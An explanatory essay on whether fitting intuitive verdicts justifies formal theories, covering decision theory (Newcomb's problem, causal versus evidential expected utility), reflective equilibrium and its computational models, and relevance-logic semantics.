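# Is matching intuitive verdicts enough to justify a formal theory of rational agency?

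## What is a formal theory of rational agency, and what would justify one?

A formal theory of rational agency is a mathematical account of what an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and values. Most such theories belong to decision theory, which dates back to 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes of a game that ends early. As Buchak explains in *Decision Theory*, Pascal valued each player's position at the average of the possible winnings, weighted by their probabilities. Under this rule, a ticket for a lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on without end is worth more than any finite sum, because each prize adds fifty cents to the average. Most people think a ticket is worth far less. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed averaging the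 satisfaction that money brings, its utility, instead of the money. An extra dollar brings less satisfaction to someone who already has many, and on Bernoulli's formula the lottery has a finite value.

Bernoulli and Cramer changed a theory partly because of a verdict, a judgment about what to choose in one particular case. Philosophers still describe cases, report which option seems right in each, and count these verdicts for or against a theory. Many defend the practice by appeal to reflective equilibrium, a state in which principles and considered judgments agree after people revise each in light of the other. Critics reply that a good fit with verdicts explains nothing if people built the theory to fit them, and that a theory needs other support.

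### What the theories contain

The main theories share the same basic elements. An agent has several options. The world may be in any of several states, which the agent cannot choose and may not know, and an option and a state together determine an outcome. The agent has credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, and utilities, which are numbers representing how much the agent values each outcome. A rule then ranks the options. The usual rule is to choose an option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

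The probabilities used to weight the utilities must be chosen with care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, and so decides not to study. Her mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on whether she passes. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives a numerical example of this kind. Suppose the student gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Passing without fun has utility 1, failing without fun −8, passing with fun 5 and failing with fun −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

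So the probability of a state has to depend on the act, and there are two ways to understand that dependence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the state conditional on the act:

EDT: EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is an option, *s* is a state, Σₛ means "add up over all the states", and P(s | a) is the probability of *s* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*. The formula measures how good the news would be that one had chosen *a*. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the state would hold if the agent did the act:

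CDT: EU(a) = Σₛ P(a □→ s) × U(a, s)

The symbol □→ stands for the counterfactual conditional "if the agent were to do *a*, then *s* would hold". Philosophers have proposed other versions of CDT, such as David Lewis's, which builds the facts about causal dependence into the states. The versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold.

The two formulas agree in the student's case, because studying is evidence of passing by helping to cause it. They can differ when an act is evidence for something it does not cause. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss does not influence the second.

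### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the case that separates the theories most sharply, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor, who is right 99% of the time whichever choice people make, has already forecast what the agent will do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this and cares only about the money.

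| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is proportional to money, EDT's formula gives:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

CDT's formula instead uses the agent's credence *p* that the million is already in the opaque box. The choice cannot affect what is there, so *p* is the same for both options. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Taking both boxes also dominates taking one, meaning it is better in every relevant state of the world.

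With these prizes, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's reliability exceeds 50.05%, so the predictor need not be 99% reliable. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) points out that a predictor who merely exploited statistical patterns among people could therefore be reliable enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. Neal argues that common sense favours taking both boxes in such a case. But Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor could exist only by simulating the agent's thoughts, in which case the person deciding cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation. A simulated agent's choice does cause the box to be full or empty, so CDT then favours one box too. If Neal is right, the verdict depends on how the predictor works, which the usual story leaves out.

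### The Smoking Lesion and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Smoking Lesion, a lesion that some people have from birth causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking and does not know whether they have the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, reports the usual verdict that they should smoke, because abstaining does nothing to remove the lesion. CDT agrees, but EDT, on the face of it, does not. The textbook chapter gives a version with a gene in place of the lesion, in which smoking adds 1 to utility, cancer subtracts 10, and the agent's credence in getting cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. By EDT's formula, smoking scores −7 and abstaining −2.

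Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence". If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion, and acting on the desire adds none. The two credences become equal, and EDT favours smoking. Some writers have tried the same defence on Newcomb's problem. Neal's careful statement of that problem rules it out by stipulating that nothing agents know about themselves, including a felt inclination towards one box, should change their estimate of the predictor's accuracy.

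The other case adapts the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example in game theory. Two prisoners in separate cells each choose whether to confess. In the textbook chapter's version, both get 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 8 years. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does. In the adapted case, the prisoners are psychological twins, and each is 80% confident that the other will choose as they do. EDT's formula gives an expected 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for silence, so EDT favours silence. CDT favours confessing, because neither prisoner's choice affects the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with CDT here. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners Dilemma*, argued that this is Newcomb's problem again, with the twin as the predictor, because the best way to predict someone's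 choice is to make a replica of them and watch what it does.

### Whose verdicts?

The Smoking Lesion is fairly uncontroversial, but Newcomb's problem has always been disputed. Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer obvious, yet "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*). Philosophers were still divided in the 2020 survey. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that 31% of the 1,071 respondents chose one box, 39% chose both and 31% gave some other answer. Decision theorists favored taking both boxes much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same survey, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists chose both boxes and 21% chose one. Their expertise may explain the difference, but it may also be that people who find CDT natural are the ones who stay in the field,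 or that people trained in a theory learn its verdicts along with its formulas.

People outside philosophy have mostly favored one box, though it is hard to tell how firmly. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the earlier figures for one-boxing: 483 of 652 *Scientific American* readers in 1974, 17 of 19 participants in a small experiment in 1979, and 65% of 40 participants in 1992. Of the paper's own two studies, the first again found a majority for one box, but the second found a majority for both. The researchers attribute the difference to the second study doing more to rule out backwards causation, the idea that a choice now might affect the earlier prediction. Some of the earlier one-boxers may therefore have been answering a different question from the one Nozick asked. A theorist who wants to match the intuitive verdict on Newcomb's problem has to settle whose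 verdict to match and how those people understood the case.

### Three kinds of support

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists declare a theory right about a case without saying what it means for a theory to perform well. One of the examples is James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, who wrote in 1999 that he was "convinced that causal decision theory has it right" about Newcomb's problem. The criticism is a little unfair to Joyce, who spends several pages at that point in the book on the difference between an act's value as news and its power to bring about good results. But the example does contain both a verdict and a reason given for it, which are easy to confuse.

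Reasons of that sort usually appeal to a principle, a general claim about rational choice, such as "Never choose a dominated option." *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) starts from the principle that a person weighing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if they did it. EDT's principle is that a rational agent never picks an act less desirable than some available alternative, and the textbook chapter concedes that on its face this is the more plausible position. One can find principles like these compelling before hearing of any predictor. More technical support of the same kind comes from axioms on preference, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). A representation theorem proves that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. These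 theorems do not settle the choice between EDT and CDT, because each theory has one, and Joyce proved a general theorem that yields either, depending on how one interprets its probabilities.

A formal theory also gains support from an account of what its formal parts mean. Philosophers disagree about utility, as Buchak's chapter explains. Some think it measures something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, while others think it is only a convenient way of summarising preferences. The difference affects what a representation theorem can justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of someone who is confused about bets on a coin. His evidence leads him to believe that heads has a 40% chance, but he bets as if it had a 60% chance. His preferences may still satisfy every axiom. The theorem then assigns heads a probability of 60%, which fits his bets but not his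 beliefs, so he can obey the axioms and still choose badly given what he believes.

CDT's formula has a similar gap, because its counterfactuals can be read in two ways. Someone who says "If I were to take one box, the opaque box would be empty" may be holding the past fixed, or may be reasoning backwards from the supposed choice to what the predictor must have foreseen. CDT supports taking both boxes only on the reading that holds the past fixed. Adopting that reading because it supports two-boxing adds nothing to the verdict. It can instead be justified on the ground that deliberation is about what one's acts can bring about, a reason that would stand even if nobody had ever thought of Newcomb's problem.

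A theory that matches intuitive verdicts may still lack other kinds of support. The philosopher Howard Sobel examined the tickle defence and concluded that where evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the right recommendation, it does not do so for the right reasons.

### Three readings of "enough"

The claim that matching verdicts justifies a theory can mean that matching them is sufficient, so a theory that agreed with all our considered verdicts would need no further defence. It can mean that matching them is necessary, so a theory that misses a firm verdict is false, however strong its other support. Or it can mean only that each match is some evidence for a theory and each miss some evidence against it.

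These claims need separate arguments. A list of cases with the approved answer beside each would match every verdict on the list, but hardly anyone would call it a theory of rationality. This counts against sufficiency but not against the other two claims. Necessity is hard to defend because the surveys show disagreement about Newcomb's problem, and no theory can agree with both camps. If every mismatch ruled out a theory, every theory would be ruled out by one camp's verdict or the other's. A defender of necessity has to restrict it to firm, widely shared verdicts, such as the one about the Smoking Lesion, and even there the tickle defence gives grounds to dispute whether EDT conflicts with the verdict. The evidential claim is the easiest to accept, but it is the least informative until someone says how much a verdict weighs against a principle.

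### What a theory is for

The right standard for a theory may also depend on what it is used for. People use decision theory to guide their own choices, to assess the choices of others, and to explain and predict what people do. José Luis Bermúdez argued in a 2009 book that no single version can do all of this. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of the book, Buchak (2009) finds that part of the case mostly convincing. One of the examples comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people, and people tend to choose a programme that saves 200 for certain over one with a 1/3 chance of saving everyone. When the same two programmes are described in terms of deaths, as 400 for certain or a 1/3 chance of none, people tend to gamble. A theory meant to predict behaviour has to match these intuitive responses, but one meant to assess behaviour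 must be free to overrule some of them, because on most views it should treat the switch as a mistake.

A theory meant to guide agents faces a further constraint, because agents can act only on considerations available to them at the time. Someone assessing the decision can know more than the agent did, and can also criticize how the agent framed the problem.

Other theorists want to design agents. Kocurek notes that functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision algorithm, was originally motivated by the search for a theory for artificial agents that might have access to their own source code. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a paper on learning agents, still discusses Newcomb's problem, which it describes as a conflict between dominance and expected utility.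 A designer can hope to replace verdicts with a measure of performance. Sjölander proposes imagining that a single decision theory is imposed on a whole population, through education or policy for example, and evaluating the theory by the results. But choosing the measure is also a philosophical decision. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem nearly always leave with more money, and defenders of CDT have long replied that the problem rewards irrational people.

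## What is reflective equilibrium, and does reaching it justify a theory?

A verdict, a principle or a measure of performance can each support a decision theory, but a critic can always ask what supports it in turn. Nelson Goodman faced this question about inference in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and Goodman asked what makes the rule valid. He answered that a rule is valid if it fits the inferences people accept in practice. Goodman thought this circle harmless because people can correct either side. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman held that once rules and inferences agree, neither needs further justification.

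In Goodman's best-known example, a rule must be revised because it supports a prediction we reject. Every emerald examined so far is green, and a simple rule of induction says to expect unexamined cases to resemble the examined ones. Call a thing "grue" if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the rule equally supports predicting that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. Nobody accepts this prediction, so the rule needs a limit on which predicates it can use, and Goodman went on to propose one.

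### Considered judgments and wide equilibrium

John Rawls brought the method into ethics to defend a theory of justice and named it "reflective equilibrium", as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* He started from considered judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a considered judgment comes from someone who is well enough informed to decide correctly, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, so someone torn over Newcomb's problem would have no considered judgment about it.

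Considered judgments can be about general principles as well as particular cases. For example, a person may hold "Never choose a dominated option" more firmly than any verdict about a particular case. So even a simple version of reflective equilibrium involves more than matching a theory to verdicts about cases.

Rawls distinguished two versions of reflective equilibrium. In a narrow equilibrium, people find principles that fit their initial judgments and make only small changes to those judgments. In a wide equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant background theories, including theories from psychology and economics. They may revise any judgment. Rawls admitted that nobody could consider all of this, and treated wide equilibrium as an ideal to approach.

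Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version of reflective equilibrium, added the requirement that background theories support a principle on grounds at least partly independent of the judgments it already fits. Suppose someone believes that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle of justice that says so. They then defend the principle with two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If they believe the theory about responsibility only because of their original belief about the badly off, their argument is circular and the principle has no more support than before.

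Daniels compared the requirement to the way scientists distinguish a law from an accidental regularity by looking at its connections with other theories. Michael DePaul replied that enough cases would expose an accidental regularity anyway. That may be true if the verdicts on the new cases are reliable, but more cases help little if all the verdicts share the same mistake.

David Lewis, who defended CDT, was more permissive than Rawls about where to start. He held that intuitions "are simply opinions", that philosophical theories are opinions too, and that a reasonable goal for a philosopher is to bring them all into equilibrium. T. M. Scanlon called reflective equilibrium the only defensible method and its apparent alternatives illusory.

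### A worked example

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) gives the example of someone who starts with three judgments. A judge must not frame an innocent person and have them executed to save five hostages from rioters. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. A bystander on a bridge must not shove a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The person then considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. The principle implies the judgments about the judge and the bridge but conflicts with the judgment about diverting the trolley.

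They could reject the principle, keep it and change their mind about the trolley, or amend it to forbid killing someone only as a means of saving others. The amended principle fits all three judgments, since the workman's death does nothing to help save the five. But the person amended it to get that fit, so Daniels would ask whether they have any other reason to think killing as a means is especially bad.

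Descriptions of the method usually leave the choice between such options to the person's sense of what is reasonable. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced that sense with a score, which they used to simulate the process on a computer. A position consists of a set of commitments (the judgments the person currently accepts) and a theory, which is a set of principles. Its score is a weighted average of three measures:

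Score = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. If *n* is the number of sentences at issue, not counting their negations, the measures are:

Account = 1 − (*d*/*n*)²

Systematicity = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)²

Faithfulness = 1 − (*r*/*n*)²

Here *d* is the total penalty for mismatch. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1, and each consequence of the theory on which the person has no view adds 0.3. The variable *p* is the number of principles, *c* is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves, and *r* is the number of starting judgments that the person has dropped or reversed.

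In the trolley example, *n* is 4, counting the three judgments and the principle. Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

1. Keep the judgments fixed and choose the theory with the best score. The principle contradicts one judgment and is not yet among the person's commitments, so *d* is 1.3. An obvious rival is a "theory" that simply lists the three judgments. It fits them better but is less systematic, and the principle wins.
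2. Keep the theory fixed and choose the commitments with the best score. The person accepts the principle and reverses their judgment about the trolley.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes. In this case nothing changes after the first round, so the process stops.

| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judgments, with the principle as theory | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
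| Original judgments, with the list as theory | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Trolley judgment reversed, principle accepted | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

The result depends on the weights. If we lower systematicity to 0.20 and raise faithfulness to 0.25, a setting Freivogel also tried, the list beats the principle in the first step, by 0.947 to 0.942. The person then rejects the principle, which raises the score to 0.950, and the process stops. They end up with all three original judgments and a theory that only repeats them. Adopting the principle and reversing the trolley judgment would have scored 0.984, but the process never reaches that position because each step changes only the theory or only the judgments.

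Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always stops, since no step lowers the score and the number of positions is finite. In 500 simulated runs from random starting judgments, it stopped at a position with the highest possible score 95% of the time. When they varied the weights instead, it did so 88% of the time. They note that writers on reflective equilibrium have said little about how to make these trade-offs. They suggest, among other things, looking for weights that give the results supporters of the method expect. That would justify the method by its match with expectations, which is awkward if the method is meant to explain why such matches justify anything.

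### The gambler's equilibrium

In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980), Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett attacked Goodman's claim that agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification either needs. Many people commit the gambler's fallacy of thinking that black becomes more likely after a run of reds on a fair roulette wheel. Some of them would endorse the general rule, even after reflection. Their rule and their inferences agree, so both are justified by Goodman's test, even though the inference is mistaken because the spins are independent.

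A natural reply is that this equilibrium is too narrow. Someone who also considered probability theory would learn that earlier spins of the wheel don't affect later ones, and could not consistently keep both the theory and the rule. In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson (2015) doubts that considering more theories is enough, because people who commit the gambler's fallacy may resist a compelling argument against it or be persuaded by a bad argument for it. McPherson recalls losing money as a teenager to a friend who clearly explained the correct reasoning about the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle, and then offered a bet on it.

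A defender of reflective equilibrium can say that a person who is unmoved by a good argument has not reflected properly. But then "reflecting properly" means responding to good arguments, and we need another standard for judging which arguments are good. Stich and Nisbett proposed looking to the equilibrium of the relevant experts. This works well for roulette, where we can check the experts independently. It helps less with Newcomb's problem, where the experts lean heavily towards taking two boxes and part of the dispute is whether their training explains why.

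### Is the method too conservative?

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium gives too much weight to what people already believe. Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that more strongly held initial moral beliefs are more credible. Peter Singer argued that people recoil from shoving a man into a trolley's path, but accept diverting the trolley, because close-up violence was possible throughout human evolution, while diverting a trolley has been possible for only a century or two. On his account, this difference explains the two judgments without giving any moral reason for them.

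Defenders reply that the method only starts from initial judgments. Rawls described even firm convictions as "provisional fixed points" and allowed that someone's sense of justice might change radically. In the worked example, the first set of weights led the person to give up a judgment that many people hold confidently. Beisbart and colleagues therefore argue that the charge has no general answer, because the method becomes more conservative as faithfulness gets more weight.

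A person seeking wide equilibrium can treat Singer's argument as one more consideration, and discount the judgment about shoving if they find the argument convincing. This seems right, but it assumes that people can correct for a bias once they know about it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) found that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

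### Do careful inquirers end up agreeing?

If two people follow the method carefully and reach conflicting theories, it is hard to see how reaching equilibrium could show that either theory is true. Freivogel ran simulations of the formal model to find out how often this happens, using 13,000 randomly generated networks of seven sentences and their logical connections, with two random sets of starting judgments for each. Only about half of the 26,000 starts led to a full equilibrium, meaning a position that has the best possible score and whose theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. Of those 13,621 starts, 10,440 led to just one full equilibrium. The others led to more than one, because the model breaks ties at random.

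Agreement between people was much rarer. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to a single full equilibrium, but only 648 of these pairs, about 27%, reached the same one.

Freivogel also tested more loosely for agreement, by checking whether two people could combine their commitments without contradiction. Among pairs in which both starts reached a full equilibrium, the share that passed rose from 7% at the beginning to 31% at the end. In further simulations, Freivogel tried every possible set of starting judgments in 30 networks. A median of 870 starts per network reached a full equilibrium, and they ended in a median of only 22 different sets of commitments. Freivogel concludes that the method promotes agreement and does not let "anything go". But in the same simulations, for every sentence in every network, some start led to an equilibrium that included the sentence and another led to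 one that included its negation.

Other modelling work also gives reason for caution. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four variants of the model by Beisbart and colleagues. They drew no general conclusion about how well the variants perform because the results depended so much on the weights and the number of sentences. Random networks of seven sentences are also very different from a real dispute, in which people can talk to each other and learn why they disagree.

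Scanlon advises people who reach different equilibria to look for where they diverged. They may have started with different judgments, considered different principles or made different revisions, and one of them may come to regret a step. If neither does, Scanlon accepts that both views may be equally justified. Lewis also accepted that there can be more than one equilibrium, and thought each person has to settle on one that survives examination.

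In decision theory, a one-boxer and a two-boxer could each revise their views carefully, reach equilibrium, and be equally justified in giving conflicting advice about Newcomb's problem. Reflective equilibrium would then give neither of them a reason to prefer their own theory.

### Bad input, bad output

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that a person can follow the method flawlessly and still end up with unreasonable beliefs. For example, someone could judge, calmly and with nothing to gain, that people are morally required to kill at random. This can be a considered judgment, because Rawls's conditions restrict only the circumstances in which people judge, not the content of their judgments. The person then looks for principles, weighs the arguments and removes every inconsistency. If they hold the judgment firmly enough, it may survive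 this process, and they will have made no mistake by the method's standards.

The obvious defense of the method is that bad input leads to bad output. Nobody blames logic when a valid argument with a false premise has a false conclusion, or scientific procedure for the findings of a scientist who refuses to give up creationism. Kelly and McGrath reject the comparison with logic because the rules of logic do not tell us which premises to use. Reflective equilibrium does tell us to start with our considered judgments, so the method itself prescribed this person's bad input.

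A defender of reflective equilibrium could instead require people to start only from judgments they are already justified in holding. This would exclude belief in a duty to kill at random, but much of the justification would then come from something other than equilibrium. A decision theorist who adopted this requirement would still have to explain why a verdict about Newcomb's problem is a justified starting point.

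Most defenders of the method oppose the change. They think people should consider all the relevant theories when working out what counts as justified, and that applying a filter beforehand would prejudge the matter. They also point out that someone who has considered the leading arguments and removed the contradictions from their views usually has a more credible position than someone who has not. This is a good reason to use the method, but it does not show that reaching equilibrium justifies a theory. Scanlon says that even if someone searches for equilibrium conscientiously, we need not conclude that they are justified in accepting the principles they reach.

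Kelly and McGrath also point to an oddity in the method's history. They read Goodman as a sceptic about inductive knowledge, who did not think we know that our predictions about unobserved cases will come true. On this reading, he proposed mutual adjustment to explain the difference between inferences that we count as valid and those that we do not, rather than as a way of getting such knowledge. The inferences people accept are obviously relevant evidence for that purpose. Philosophers who use the same method to discover what is really right or rational have a much more ambitious aim.

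Rawls's aims were sometimes modest too. He described the study of moral conceptions as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. McPherson argues that this leaves defenders of reflective equilibrium with an unattractive choice. The method may be well suited to describing our own moral outlook, but few moral philosophers think that is all they are doing. If they want to find out what is right, they still have to ask whether that outlook is correct. A decision theorist faces the same choice. A theory in equilibrium with someone's judgments about Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion may accurately describe how that person thinks about choice, but that doesn't settle whether a rational agent would choose that way.

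### Disputes about method

McPherson's other main objection is that the method cannot settle disagreements about how to do philosophy. Joshua Greene, for example, has used psychological evidence to argue that people's judgments against harming one person to save several are largely rationalised emotional reactions, and that moral theorists should not rely on them. McPherson thinks Greene's argument fails but is reasonable enough that anyone seeking wide equilibrium must consider it, along with the arguments on the other side. The method therefore leaves each person to resolve the dispute about which judgments to trust.

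Scanlon concedes that the charge of emptiness is "largely correct", but denies that the method is entirely empty, because it rules out deciding in advance that one class of judgments is justified on some other basis, or that another class should not count at all. McPherson accepts that this gives the method some content, and argues that it therefore has real alternatives, such as the view that certain judgments carry special weight whether or not the person reflecting agrees. Scanlon's method lets people consider that view, but it affects the result only if they find it convincing.

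Decision theorists have exactly this kind of dispute. Some give great weight to verdicts about strange cases involving predictors, others trust principles such as dominance more, and some philosophers deny that a verdict can directly justify a theory at all. Someone seeking wide equilibrium has to consider all these positions. The theory they end up with may depend on which position they accept, and they cannot work out which to accept from the instruction to bring their beliefs into agreement.

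## Does a logic need a semantics that explains its verdicts as well as fitting them?

Philosophers of logic had a similar dispute in the 1970s about logics that gave the verdicts their inventors wanted before anyone could say what the formulas meant. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so from "It is raining and it is not raining" one can infer that snow is black. The premise entails "It is raining", which entails "It is raining or snow is black", because an "or" sentence is true if at least one of its parts is true. The premise also entails "It is not raining", which rules out the first part and leaves "Snow is black". Many people feel that something is wrong with this inference, because the weather has nothing to do with the colour of snow.

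Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed relevant logics to block such proofs. They rejected the last step, disjunctive syllogism, which goes from "A or B" and "not A" to B. As De (2022) recounts in *On the semantics for relevance logic*, they agreed that this inference never leads from truth to falsehood, but held that it is a fallacy of relevance.

They also had a way to track relevance within a proof. We may conclude "If A, then B" only if we used the assumption A to reach B. Suppose we assume A, then assume A → B (the arrow means "if ..., then ..."), and infer B. We used both assumptions, so we may conclude A → ((A → B) → B). But if we assume A and then assume B, we don't use B to reach A, so we may not conclude A → (B → A), which is a theorem of classical logic. This explains the verdicts in terms of how people construct proofs, but it leaves open what must hold for an "if" sentence to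 be true.

In *The Semantics of Entailment* (1973), Routley and Meyer wrote in mock-biblical style that many people liked the new logics, "for they captureth the intuitions", but many more scorned them "in that they hadeth no semantics".

### The ternary relation

Routley and Meyer took their model from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Saul Kripke had given it a semantics in which sentences hold or fail at various points, such as possible worlds, and a relation R connects the points. "Necessarily A" holds at a point x when A holds at every point y such that Rxy. Routley and Meyer used a relation between three points instead of two:

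A → B holds at x if and only if, for all y and z such that Rxyz, if A holds at y, then B holds at z.

The important difference is that the clause evaluates A at one point and B at another. Suppose Rxyz, and B holds at y but not at z. Then even B → B fails at x. If A holds at x, then A holds there without B → B, so A → (B → B) is not a theorem. Relevant logicians want this result, since A may have nothing to do with B. If y and z always had to be the same point, B → B would hold everywhere and A → (B → B) would be a theorem.

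The clause alone yields few of the theorems of R, the relevant logic that Routley and Meyer were studying (logicians use the same letter for the logic and the relation). The rest come from conditions on the relation. A formula of the form A → B is a logical truth in this semantics when B holds at every point where A holds, so we can check two examples directly:

- To get (A & (A → B)) → B, require that Raaa for every point a. If A and A → B both hold at a, the clause applies with a in all three places, so B holds at a.
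- To get A → ((A → B) → B), require that whenever Rabc, also Rbac. Suppose A holds at a, and take any b and c such that Rabc and A → B holds at b. Then Rbac, so B holds at c, which is what (A → B) → B needs in order to hold at a.

Other conditions give other relevant logics. Brady (2017) recalls in *Some Concerns Regarding Ternary-relation Semantics and Truth-theoretic Semantics in General* that when the semantics first appeared, Len Goddard remarked that its conditions simply match the axioms one to one. Johan van Benthem asked whether the semantics lacked explanatory power because nothing could falsify it. If a logician can add a condition whenever a wanted theorem is missing, getting the theorem is no evidence that the semantics is right.

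Conditions on R match axioms in modal logic too, so the matching cannot be the whole problem. But in modal logic we can often say what R is and then find out which conditions it meets. If the points are times and Rxy means that y is later than x, then "necessarily A" means that A will hold at all later times. Anything later than a later time is itself later, so if A will always hold, then it will always be true that A will always hold. No time is later than itself, so "A will always hold" does not imply that A holds now. The first principle is a theorem and the second is not because of these facts about time, regardless of what we hoped to prove.

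### Copeland's objection

A pure semantics is a mathematical structure that fits a logic's theorems, and an applied semantics also includes an account of what the structure means. In *On when a semantics is not a semantics* (1979), Jack Copeland argued that Routley and Meyer had supplied only a pure semantics, and he based much of his argument on their treatment of "not". Routley and Meyer pair each point a with a point a*, and "not A" holds at a when A fails at a*. Suppose A holds at a and fails at a*, and B fails at a. Then A, "not A" and "A or B" all hold at a, but B does not, so disjunctive syllogism is invalid.

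Copeland replied that this is no argument against disjunctive syllogism as people ordinarily understand it. Relevant logicians' complaint is about what "entails" means, so they must leave "not" and "or" with their classical meanings and show that the inference fails because of what entailment requires. Changing the meaning of "not" until the inference fails shows only that a different inference, written with the same symbols, is invalid.

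Routley answered that the new negation behaves exactly like the classical one at consistent and complete points. De observes that this is not very informative, because those points are classical by definition. Routley also compared a* to the reverse side of a gramophone record, which Copeland did not accept as an explanation. Even J. Michael Dunn, a leading relevant logician, called the star operation "an ultimate mystery".

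Dunn argued for including points at which contradictions hold because people sometimes believe or suppose contradictory things, and a semantics should be able to describe what they believe. This gives the points a meaning, but it may not be one that is relevant to validity. David Lewis thought it certain that no truth has a true negation. If he was right, a point where A and "not A" both hold describes a possible state of someone's mind but not of the world, and it is unclear why an inference must work there to be valid.

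### A semantics that gave the wrong answer

Alasdair Urquhart had developed a semantics with a meaning of its own at about the same time. The points are pieces of information, and any two can be combined. A → B holds at X when, for every piece of information Y that supports A, X and Y together support B. For formulas containing only "if", Urquhart's semantics validates exactly the theorems of R. Once "and" and "or" are added, it also validates this formula, which R does not prove:

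((A → (B ∨ C)) & (B → D)) → (A → (D ∨ C))

Here ∨ means "or". Suppose X supports both parts of the first half, and Y supports A. Then X and Y together support B or support C. If they support C, they support "D or C". If they support B, adding X again gives support for D. But X is already included, so X and Y alone support D, and therefore "D or C".

The formula seems reasonable in ordinary cases. If Ann is at work, she is in her office or in the lab, and if she is in her office, she is at her desk. So if she is at work, she is at her desk or in the lab. In R, one can prove the formula only with an extra premise, such as "If C, then C". Bimbó, Dunn and Ferenz (2018), in *Two manuscripts, one by Routley, one by Meyer*, describe how Meyer and Dunn treated the mismatch as a fault in the semantics. Meyer restored the fit with R by using a ternary relation that Routley had mentioned briefly in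 a draft that mainly pursued an approach like Urquhart's.

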